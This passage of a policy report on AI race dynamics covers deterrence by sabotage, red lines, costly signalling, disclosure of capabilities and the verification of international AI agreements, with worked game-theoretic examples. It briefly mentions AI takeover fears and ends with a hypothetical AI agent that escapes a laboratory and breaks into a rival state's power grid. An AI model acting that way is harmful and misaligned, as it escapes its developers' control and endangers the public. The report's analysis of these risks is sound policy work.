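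**Sabotage may only cause delay.** Developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model. The Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the war games that MIRI describes, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them.

How much this matters depends on how bad a failed attempt would be for the state making it. Suppose a state values success at 100 and holding back at 0.

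| Loss if sabotage stops the project | Chance of stopping it needed to deter the state |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 300 | 25% |

The first row matches an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote. If a state would lose its programme by stopping voluntarily, it loses nothing more by continuing until someone sabotages the programme. If sabotage is less certain, a rival would have to threaten something beyond the programme to deter the state, as in the lower rows. MIRI warns that such threats make uncontrolled escalation more likely.

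Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. If rivals threaten only the riskiest methods, the state can still pursue safer ones, so it gives up less by holding back than Rehman and colleagues assume. A state that presses on has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. If it fortifies its project and refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn something about its intentions. These are reasons to expect a slower race, and they support the claim that MAIM would prevent a bid for dominance only if the state has an acceptable alternative.

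**States may not think the danger is severe enough.** Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two other critics, doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are only months apart. They and Abecassis also doubt that governments have the foresight to take aggressive action in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. They add that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology.

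But preparing an attack is much easier than ordering one. An intelligence agency can prepare an attack in case it proves useful, while a head of government has to believe the danger justifies ordering it. A leader who calls the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, as Trump has, is unlikely to attack a foreign project to prevent a takeover, although he might attack it to stop a rival from gaining power. MIRI asks why states have not already tried to stop each other's AI projects with anything stronger than export controls. States may be waiting for the danger to become clearer, or they may not take the threat as seriously as the theory requires.

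MIRI would prefer earlier limits on things that are easier to monitor, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Such limits would make violations easier to detect, but they would also delay many harmless uses of AI, so states would have to give up more to comply.

### Checklist before declaring a red line

1. **Can the declarer observe the limit in time?** Suppose catastrophe begins at 100 units, measurements can be wrong by 10, and the activity could grow by another 15 before a response takes effect. The limit should then be no higher than 75. If that would forbid too much ordinary activity, the declarer needs to measure something else or find a faster response.

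2. **Will the rival know the limit before it makes the decision?** The declarer should work out when the rival will approve the plan, commit the money or make promises to allies, and speak before then. For a data centre that takes years to build, that means before construction, not before the first training run. It should also ask the rival to describe the limit in its own words, which might have exposed the disagreement over "offensive" weapons in 1962.

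3. **Will the response still be worth carrying out?** Suppose B's success would cost A 50, and sabotage would cost A 5 through retaliation. If sabotage lowers B's chance of success by 20 percentage points, it is worth 10 to A, so A will probably go through with it. If it lowers that chance by only 5 points, it is worth 2.5, and B can work out that A would be better off doing nothing. A could stake its reputation on responding anyway, but it would then have to pay that price even if it had put the limit in the wrong place. A milder response that costs A less than 2.5 and lowers B's chance by the same amount would be easier to believe.

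## Choose signals of intention that others have reason to believe

A declared limit restrains a rival only if the rival believes that the state will enforce it, and a promise to pause must also be believed to have any effect. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state A with a *C* of 1 races whatever its rival B does, but it does better if B pauses, so it gains by telling B that it will pause too. Because an A that intended to pause would say the same thing, B can learn nothing from the statement. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that the speaker loses nothing by making.

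How much B can learn from a signal depends on how much more often sincere states send it than insincere ones. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A will pause, and needs to be 31% sure before pausing itself. If sincere states always send the signal and insincere ones send it half the time, the signal doubles B's odds that A will pause from 1:4 to 1:2, or 33%, and B pauses. If insincere states always send it too, B's estimate stays at 20%. A costly signal conveys intention because an actor with other intentions would lose too much by sending it.

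Cheap talk is sometimes useful. In Abbink and colleagues' experiment, for example, free chat made war less common. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* describes another case, in which businesses make expensive changes because they expect two leaders to cooperate. If the changes are expensive enough, a leader's words alone can reveal what the leader intends. For instance, if announcing a pause made investors pull their money out of A's AI companies, A would damage its own programme by announcing one while planning to race.

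Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that an AI company's statement of ethical commitment cannot by itself show that the company will behave ethically. Such a statement is informative only if companies that make one reliably behave better than those that don't. Rosenstock suggests asking how easily a company could send a signal without doing what it implies, but also warns that an expensive signal may leave a company unable to compete.

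### Four kinds of costly signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their words believable. They can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or they can tie their hands by creating "audience costs", the punishment they would suffer at home for not following through. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of signal, based on whether the state pays the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on what the state does afterwards.

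| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does it depend on what the state does later? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk cost** | Now | No | The expense of mobilising troops |
| **Instalment cost** | Later | No | Maintaining a nuclear base in an ally's country |
| **Tying hands** | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise that voters would punish a leader for breaking |
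| **Reducible cost** | Now | Yes, the state recovers some of it by keeping its word | Bomb shelters, which reduce a state's losses if it carries out a threat to fight |

Most real signals combine more than one type. Mobilising troops costs money immediately and also improves a state's chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive later. Building a nuclear base is a sunk cost, while running it is an instalment cost, which Quek roughly estimates at $260 million a year for one NATO base.

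Reducible costs may explain why some small gestures have influenced rivals. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the Guantanamo naval base. The evacuation would have reduced American losses in a war without improving his chance of winning it. Shortly before Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement, Soviet intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Quek counts this order as a reducible cost too. But Khrushchev had also just learned that American forces were on high alert and that an invasion of Cuba might be close, so nobody can tell how much the hospital order influenced him.

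### What Quek's experiments found

In December 2017, Quek ran four online experiments with 1,707 American adults. They read that country X had threatened war unless country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Each person read about one kind of signal, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly.

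| Average credibility | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk cost** | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| **Tying hands** | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| **Instalment cost** | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| **Reducible cost** | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs and tied hands, a high cost made the threat significantly more believable than no cost, but a low cost didn't. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. High instalment costs were significantly more convincing than low ones, but not significantly more convincing than no cost, perhaps because people discount future costs. Only reducible costs made the threat more credible at both the low and high levels.

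The advantage of reducible costs is smaller than it looks. When the cost is zero, all four signals are the same bare threat, yet their scores range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording of the descriptions therefore seems to have influenced people more than most of the changes in cost did. Reducible costs had the lowest score at zero cost, and at the high cost they did no better than tied hands. The participants were also judging an imaginary dispute between two other countries.

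*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) reports an earlier experiment in which one player could threaten another and pay a sunk cost to back up the threat. Players with high resolve were more likely to pay, so the payment did contain information about their resolve. But the players who received the threat were just as likely to give in without the payment as with it, perhaps because the cost was low, at 2 on the scale of 10. A government that has paid for a signal can therefore easily overestimate how much its rival has learned, and should look for evidence that the rival has changed its mind before relying on the signal.

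### Resolve and restraint

Quek's experiments were about threats. A threat needs a signal of resolve, which shows that a state will respond if its rival crosses a limit. A preventive policy often also needs a signal of restraint, which shows that the state will not exploit a rival that holds back.

The same action can strengthen one of these signals and weaken the other. Bomb shelters make a country's threat to fight more believable because they reduce the harm it would suffer in a war, but they also make starting a war less dangerous for it. Carl Spaatz, a former US Air Force chief of staff, thought Soviet civilian shelters could be one of the most significant indicators of Soviet intentions. Keeping laboratories staffed during a pause has the same drawback.

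A can reduce this conflict by choosing preparations that are more useful for responding than for striking first. If its laboratories needed three months to restart, it could still respond to a violation that lasted for years, but it would gain little from a sudden attempt to get ahead.

### When an aggressive state will pay as much

The state that will sacrifice most to make its promise of restraint believed may be the one its rival should trust least. Threats are different, because the state that cares most about a dispute will usually sacrifice most to prove it. Suppose A is either restrained or aggressive, and B will start a preventive war unless it trusts A. Being trusted is worth 10 to a restrained A, because it avoids the war. It is worth 40 to an aggressive A, which avoids the war and can later gain another 30 by exploiting B.

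| | Restrained A gets | Aggressive A gets |
|---|---|---|
| **B trusts A, and the signal was free** | 10 | 40 |
| **A pays a sunk cost of 9** | 1 | 31 |
| **A pays a sunk cost of 15** | −5 | 25 |
| **A faces a penalty of 35 for breaking its promise** | 10 | 10 if it keeps the promise, 5 if it breaks it |

The aggressive state would pay any sunk cost that the restrained state would pay. A cost of 15 is even worse as reassurance, because only the aggressive state would pay it.

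The penalty turns exploitation from a gain of 30 into a loss of 5, so even an aggressive A keeps its promise. B still doesn't know which kind of state A is, because both kinds would accept the penalty, but B can rely on the promise either way.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) finds the same pattern in a formal model. Sunk costs and instalment costs cannot distinguish restrained states from aggressive ones, because a state incurs them whatever it does later. Tying hands can keep the peace if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from exploitation (30 in this model). A reducible cost, such as a deposit that A gets back by keeping its promise, must meet the same condition.

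### When a risky first step reveals intention

Sunk costs failed in that example because the aggressive state gained more from being trusted, which isn't always so. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that trustworthy actors can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd uses this to discuss how the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev tried to reassure other states at the end of the Cold War.

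Roussel and colleagues' model can satisfy this condition. Suppose the contest is equally likely to end in either of two periods. A pauses alone in the first period, and B then decides whether to pause in the second. If B refuses, A resumes racing.

| A's *C* | Loss from pausing alone | Gain if B then pauses | Chance of B responding that A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 72% |

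(The losses and gains are relative to a mutual race. A state with a *C* of 1 would race in the second period even if B paused.)

If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will respond, it pauses first only if its *C* is 4, so B has good reason to trust A if it pauses. But if B is almost certain to respond, A will pause first even if its *C* is 1, so B can't tell from the pause whether to trust A. A state that is known to be easily reassured is therefore more likely to receive false reassurance.

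*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's model in the laboratory. The signals had the predicted effects, but players cooperated significantly less often than predicted, and the chance of successful reassurance depended heavily on the conditions. A reviewer should therefore expect a first step to fail more often than a calculation like this one suggests.

### Promises by a state that may become dominant

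Patell and Guest focus mainly on the United States. They consider a future where it develops powerful AI well before other countries and gains a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way across every form of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They stress that such an advantage may be impossible. But a rival might start a preventive war if it feared the United States would gain one, so the United States could benefit from showing in advance that it wouldn't use its AI to threaten the rival's survival.

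American companies are building this technology, but a rival may see little difference between them and the American government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as part of American state power. The government may therefore have to reassure rivals about AI that it doesn't control.

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to a believable promise. The first, the "power-shift problem", is that the promise must still hold once the state has become much stronger. A penalty of 35 deters a state from exploiting its rival when doing so is worth 30, but powerful AI might raise that gain to 300. The second obstacle is that audience costs could shrink. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments may have no way to punish a state that no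 longer needs them.

The "type-shift problem" is that a restrained state may become aggressive, either because new leaders take over or because the prospect of dominance changes the current ones. In Patell and Guest's model, B tolerates this risk only if its probability is no greater than B's loss from a preventive war divided by its loss from being exploited. If B would lose 20 from war and 100 from exploitation, the limit is 20%. If each presidential election carried a 6% chance of such a change, the cumulative chance would exceed 20% by the fourth election.

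Patell and Guest apply this limit to tied hands too, but a large enough penalty partly avoids it. In the earlier example, a penalty of 35 would deter an aggressive successor as well, unless the successor valued exploitation at more than 35. A designer should therefore set the penalty high enough to deter the most aggressive successor that the rival considers plausible, which may be far higher than the current government thinks it needs.

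### Make exploitation costly or impossible

Ordinary political measures would help a little. The United States could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, or write that principle into the documents that set out how its AI systems should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before using force, which would make a broken promise more embarrassing. Such a law would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered a fast attack by machines. Some reassurances could cause alarm. If the Pentagon announced new oversight of AI-derived weapons, a rival might conclude that such weapons were close.

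Patell and Guest also describe stronger measures, most of which depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

| Measure | How it would work | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Escrow** | A foreign custodian holds AI chips that the United States can use remotely, and seizes or destroys them if it attacks | The loss may be trivial to a dominant state, which might also take the chips back by force |
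| **Automatic degradation** | A detected first strike cuts the power to important military data centres | A false alarm could disable them, and new systems might lack the mechanism |
| **Active shields** | Weapons can fire only in response to an attack | Either side might fool the sensors, and the United States might keep other weapons |
| **Limits on AI systems** | The systems lack the ability to help destroy another state, or refuse to do so | Developers can't yet make refusals reliable, and ordinary research could still produce weapons |

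Escrow and automatic degradation work only if the penalty they impose outweighs the gain from an attack. Escrow also fails if the custodian returns the assets too soon, because an aggressive state could wait to get them back and then attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest putting chips in escrow, since the United States could leave them abroad indefinitely while continuing to use them.

Active shields and limits on AI systems would remove the option of exploitation. Patell and Guest call this a "foreclosure guarantee". A complete guarantee would reassure a rival whatever it thought of American intentions, but the rival would need very demanding inspections to confirm that no hidden or later system lacked the restriction. The United States would also have to give up some useful research whose inventions could have military uses.

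### Why partial reassurance may be enough

No available measure would reassure a rival that was certain the United States would become dominant and attack it. But Patell and Guest argue that a real rival would probably doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy other states. These doubts reduce how much reassurance the United States has to provide.

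The rival that would lose 20 from a preventive war and 100 from being exploited attacks if it thinks the chance of being exploited is above 20%. Suppose American signals lower, from 75% to 50%, its estimate of the chance that a dominant United States would exploit it.

| Chance, as the rival sees it, that the United States becomes dominant | Chance of exploitation before the signals | Chance of exploitation after them | Result |
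|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 50% | The rival attacks either way |
| 30% | 22.5% | 15% | The signals prevent the attack |

(This assumes that a preventive war would certainly stop the American programme. If it might fail, the rival has less reason to attack.)

The reassurance may not have to last forever. If the rival expects to catch up within ten years, it needs to believe the promise only for those ten years. However, the rival may find American dominance more plausible as AI improves, so a signal that is strong enough now could be too weak in three years.

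### A true warning that officials doubted

In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces were advancing towards the 38th parallel, the line between South and North Korea. China Mail's *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950) reported that Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, had said publicly that China would not stand idle if "imperialism" invaded its neighbour. On 3 October he spoke to the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950) summarises his message as a warning that China would "take charge of the issue" if American soldiers crossed the parallel, though Zhou didn't mention sending troops.

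The version that reached Washington was more explicit. *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (Webb, 1950), a State Department telegram of 5 October, reported that China would send troops if American forces crossed, but not if only South Koreans did. The department had already forwarded the warning to the Army on 3 October, according to Thompson's *China Threatens Intervention in Korean War (3 OCT 1950)*. The problem was therefore not a missed or vague message.

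Many American officials still called the threat a bluff or doubted that China would intervene openly, according to *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (2007). American forces crossed the parallel. Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand* recounts that about 80,000 Chinese troops entered Korea between 14 October and 1 November without Washington's knowledge.

The warning was true, but China also had good reason to send it as a bluff, because a verbal warning risked little and might have kept the Americans out. Suppose officials thought there was a 20% chance that China would fight. Suppose they also thought China was certain to send the warning if it intended to fight, and 80% likely to send it if it did not. The warning should then have raised their estimate only to about 24%.

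China could have sent a more convincing signal by openly massing troops for an invasion. More than two-thirds of the force that crossed had been near the border since July. But an open build-up would have helped the Americans prepare. By hiding its crossing, China gained surprise but gave up any chance that its troops would deter the advance.

Officials could also have acted on the warning without believing it. If a war with China would have been ten times as bad as stopping at the parallel, any chance of war above 10% was reason enough to stop. Kirk (1950), the American ambassador in Moscow, came close to this view a few days before Zhou met Panikkar. He thought China was probably hoping to bluff the United Nations, but added that "prudence is indicated".

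## Decide what to disclose and how to verify it

A disclosure can make an actor more credible but also help its rival, as an open build-up of Chinese troops could have done in 1950. An actor might reveal its capability, risk threshold, planned response or compliance with an agreement, and each affects other actors differently.

| What A reveals | Whose behaviour changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
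| **Capability** | Rivals deciding how hard to race | They slow down if the gap is large and speed up if it is small |
| **Risk threshold** | A rival deciding whether to pause | If A is cautious, the rival pauses more readily in a coordination game and less readily in chicken |
| **Planned response** | A rival deciding whether to cross a limit | It holds back if the response would cost more than it gains by crossing |
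| **Compliance** | Other parties deciding whether to stay in an agreement | They stay if A has kept its word and leave or retaliate if it hasn't |

Disclosing thresholds can make a pause possible. In the earlier example, each state knew only its own *C*, which could be anywhere from 0 to 6, and two states with a *C* of 2.5 both raced. If each could prove its *C* to the other, a mutual pause would become stable, although a mutual race would remain stable too. But no inspector can measure a government's *C*, so the government would need to back up its claim with an action it would not take if the claim were false. Capability and compliance leave physical evidence that outsiders can sometimes check.

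### When rivals learn how close they are

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. A state that leads by *L* in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*mL*)), where *m* is the race's decisiveness, and when *m* is low, luck matters more than a small lead.

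The winner then uses the technology, and the winner's safety level is the chance that it avoids a disaster harming both states. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η measures enmity. The table gives the chance of disaster when η is 0.9 and both states know each other's capability.

| Gap in capability | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
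| 0 | 56% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 53% |
| 1 | 10% | 9% |

(These figures follow from each state's best choice in the published model.)

Rivals take the fewest precautions when their capabilities are equal, because giving up a little safety can decide who wins. When the capability gap is 1, the leader can take nearly every precaution and still expect to win. Publishing capabilities therefore makes the race safer if it reveals a large gap and more dangerous if it reveals a tie.

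If each state knows only its own capability, strong states take more precautions and weak ones take fewer. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this secrecy is safer on average than openness if the race is very decisive, but less safe if it is less decisive. In their main example (μ = 1.44, η = 0.9), the switch comes when decisiveness, *m*, is 6, which means a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

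The σ of 0.1 in Roussel and colleagues' model corresponds to an *m* of 10, above the switch. The comparison is rough because the racing states in that model can't choose how many safety precautions to skip, but it suggests that exact public rankings could make such a race more dangerous.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942, American officials could forecast the remaining work fairly accurately. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that disclosure is most useful early, when progress is uncertain. A designer who therefore requires regular reporting only in the early stage should announce at the start when it will end, because rivals might take an unexplained stop as a sign of a breakthrough.

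In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had earlier studied the extreme case in which the best-performing team always wins. Here are their results for two teams.

| Range of capability, μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

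(The percentages are chances of disaster, worked out from the published formulas.)

The danger comes from close races when information is public, and from a weak team winning when it is private, which happens only if the other team is weak too. When capabilities vary widely, two weak teams are less common than two closely matched ones, so private information is safer. When capabilities vary little and enmity is low, as in the last row, public information is safer.

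Both papers therefore find that public knowledge of capabilities can increase the danger when rivals are hostile, their capabilities vary widely and a small lead decides the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that openness becomes the safer option once luck matters enough. Both papers also find that states would be at least as safe if they didn't know even their own capabilities, but governments can't choose to forget what their laboratories have achieved.

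Two Cold War races are loose parallels. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force, and the US Air Force believed it was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Honest disclosure might have slowed the build-up. By contrast, the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 was a real, public achievement, and it led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme he had given low priority. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their model, not to test it, and neither race was mainly a choice about safety.

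### Inspection can expose too much

An inspector who visits a military base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, monitoring must reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

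Suppose B would gain 30 by cheating undetected and lose 70 if caught. To deter B, inspections then have to catch cheating at least 30% of the time. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 20 to A, and that more thorough inspections give A more militarily useful information.

| Military value to A of each extra percentage point of detection | Detection needed to deter B | Detection above which A would exploit what it learns | Result |
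|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 50% | An agreement can work between 30% and 50% |
| 1 | 30% | 20% | No agreement can work |

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the sides could rely on good enough monitoring instead of trust.

Their historical evidence fits the model. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to check Germany. The most successful agreements limited large warships, which rivals could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not how much arming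 a better inspection method would have prevented.

A designer can ease the problem by limiting something else. Coe and Vaynman expect a ban on producing the material for nuclear weapons to need less intrusive inspections than a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants, while assembly could be hidden in many military bases.

The timing of an offer can matter too. Vaynman argues in a later book that leadership changes and social unrest can make agreements possible. Then rivals that used to rely on informal understandings sign lightly monitored agreements as a hedge, while rivals that expect deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

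### When silence looks like guilt

Suppose A has a hidden stockpile of 0 to 100 units, with every amount equally likely, and can prove the true amount without expense or other harm. A loses 1 for each unit that B thinks A has. If A stayed silent whatever the amount, B would assume the average, 50 units. A would then gain by disclosing any amount below 50, so B would take silence to mean 75 units on average. A would then gain by disclosing any amount below 75 too, and this would continue until A gained by disclosing any amount below the full 100.

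The result changes if proof is expensive, for instance because it exposes other military secrets.

| Cost to A of proving the amount | A discloses if it has | Average stockpile if A stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Less than 100 units | 100 |
| 20 | Less than 60 units | 80 |
| 40 | Less than 20 units | 60 |
| 50 or more | It never discloses | 50 |

In the last row, A stays silent for the same reason whether it has no stockpile or a large one, so B learns nothing from the silence. Before treating a refusal as an admission, B should ask what an innocent A would lose by complying.

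Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but proving this required it to allow intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it obstructed the most intrusive ones because it feared the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq's weapons programmes were continuing, but they based this almost entirely on presumption. The lack of direct evidence did not reassure them because Iraq had hidden the programmes well before. They had some reason to suspect Iraq's aims, since it planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, but its obstruction was poor evidence that it had weapons.

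Silence about capability is harder to interpret than silence about compliance. If strong states demonstrate their strength to deter rivals, a silent state is probably weak. But a strong state may also hide its progress to avoid a race or punishment. South Africa, for example, secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990.

### A penalty for reporting bad news

Other countries' reactions can also harm a country that discloses information. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries restricted travel from southern Africa. South African officials complained that the world was punishing the country for detecting the variant quickly.

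Suppose travel bans cost a country 10 and the foreign help that follows an early report is worth 4. Reporting an outbreak then leaves the country 6 worse off. If it stays silent, it suffers the bans only if someone else discovers the outbreak, so it does better by staying silent whenever the chance of discovery is below 60%. Compensation worth 6, or a milder restriction costing 4, would remove the incentive to stay silent.

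The Omicron travel bans show that a country can suffer for reporting openly, but not that other countries have delayed their reports as a result. Governments may also have good reasons to restrict travel. Restrictions discourage reporting when they fall harder on a country that detects a danger than on one that has the same danger but doesn't look for it. An AI regulator could make this mistake by restricting a developer that finds a dangerous capability while leaving alone a competitor that never tests for it.

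### What inspectors of AI can check now

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether states could verify several kinds of AI agreement today, and whether five years of serious effort would help.

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
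| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A pause in AI development belongs in the fourth row. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are computing. A power meter gives more detail, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains why it isn't enough when the operator controls the workload and the machines' settings and the inspector sees only total power. The meter can't confirm that the declared work ran, so an operator could skip some of it and use the electricity for something else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines a finer measurement, the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, including cases where training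 is hidden among declared work for users. Even a reliable test on one chip would fall far short of a reliable test of a data centre run by a hostile government.

Some checks already work without revealing secrets. In "confidential computing", a chip runs a program in isolation, so that one party can test another's private data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated such a check. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers this technology probably good enough for commercial models, but not for state secrets that the United States or China would try hard to steal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using it on AI chips to prove to a regulator what workload they ran still requires research and development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining protections inside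 the chips with others around them, such as tamper-evident cameras, in case one fails.

Harack and colleagues propose a stronger system with two main parts. Devices in each data centre would record cryptographic commitments, short codes that identify the data in a computation without revealing it. Inspectors could later select a computation and ask the operator to send the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Computers there would check the data against the codes and report only whether the computation had followed the rules.

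Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, design a version of the recording device. It would tap every wire that carries information between a group of AI chips and the outside world, so that an operator could not secretly export the results of undeclared work. They estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

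Such devices monitor only the sites that someone has found or declared, so a designer also needs a way to search for covert projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible checks and treats that search as a separate task from monitoring declared chips.

The system doesn't have to catch every violation immediately to deter cheating. Suppose the contest in the earlier example of a conditional pause lasted 12 months. A B with a *C* of 1 would gain by cheating only if it could race in secret for about nine months, and a B with a *C* of 0 only if it could do so for a little over three. Inspectors who reliably found a secret programme within three months would therefore deter both, provided A could respond at once.

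*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding secure processors and tamper-proof enclosures to existing equipment would take 1–3 years, and that replacing the equipment with more secure chips would take 2–5 years. If governments wait for a crisis before starting this work, they may have to accept a first pause that they can only partly verify.

### Will states accept the inspections?

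Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and exist throughout the economy. In their view, inspectors could verify limits on general AI models only by seeing algorithms and data that reveal military and commercial secrets. They would rather leading states and companies agreed to make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on separate hardware.

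The disagreement depends largely on whether a neutral data centre can check computations without leaking anything else. If it can, inspectors no longer need to see the secrets that Vaynman and Volpe worry about. Nobody has shown that such a system can resist a major power. The two sides are closer on weapons, since Harack and colleagues also expect verification there to remain limited.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that better technology will solve the problem of verification. An inspector could learn from logs of chip use how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, and better AI could extract more from the same logs years later. A state that fears this will provide less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access. Daley therefore wants the inspected state to be able to check what the inspectors collect, keep and pass on.

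He also points out that governments decide politically how much uncertainty they will accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven, and neither number came directly from the science. The two governments failed to agree on a full ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The designer of a verification system should negotiate an acceptable detection rate and response time before choosing the equipment.

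Even perfect monitoring of computation would not fully reveal how capable a model is. Developers can train better models with the same amount of computation and can sometimes improve a finished model by giving it more time to reason. A limit on computation therefore needs regular revision.

### Who should receive the information

The audience can matter as much as the content. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two players each search one of two places for a treasure. If neither knows where it is, each expects half of its value. A player who alone learns the location expects three-quarters, but if both learn it, each again expects half. The paper is about advice from AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to a security weakness that inspectors discover. If they publish it, an attacker can use it as easily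 as a defender. Mattsson and colleagues also construct a game in which partial disclosure helps only the defender, while full disclosure doesn't.

| What to disclose | To whom | When | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General progress** | Rivals and the public | Early, while luck matters more than a small lead | Broad ranges, and an end date announced in advance |
| **Exact capability** | Independent evaluators | Before each major advance | Rivals learn only whether it has passed an agreed limit |
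| **Risk threshold** | Possible partners in a pause | Before negotiations | Costly signals, and more caution if the game may be chicken |
| **Planned response** | The rival's decision-makers | Before the rival commits itself | A clear limit, with the methods of response kept secret |
| **Compliance** | Other parties, through neutral inspectors | Often enough to find a breach before it pays | Pass-or-fail results, and a record of what inspectors take away |
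| **A newly discovered danger** | Those who can reduce the harm | As soon as the evidence justifies action | Limited restrictions and compensation for the reporter |
| **Security weaknesses** | Only those who can fix them | Immediately | No publication until they are fixed |

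## Set up a warning channel and agree what an alert means

Prompt disclosure can also stop an accident from turning into a conflict. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, escapes from a laboratory in state A and breaks into the computers that run state B's power grid. B can see the intrusion but can't tell whether A's government ordered it. If A says it didn't, B has to decide whether to believe A.

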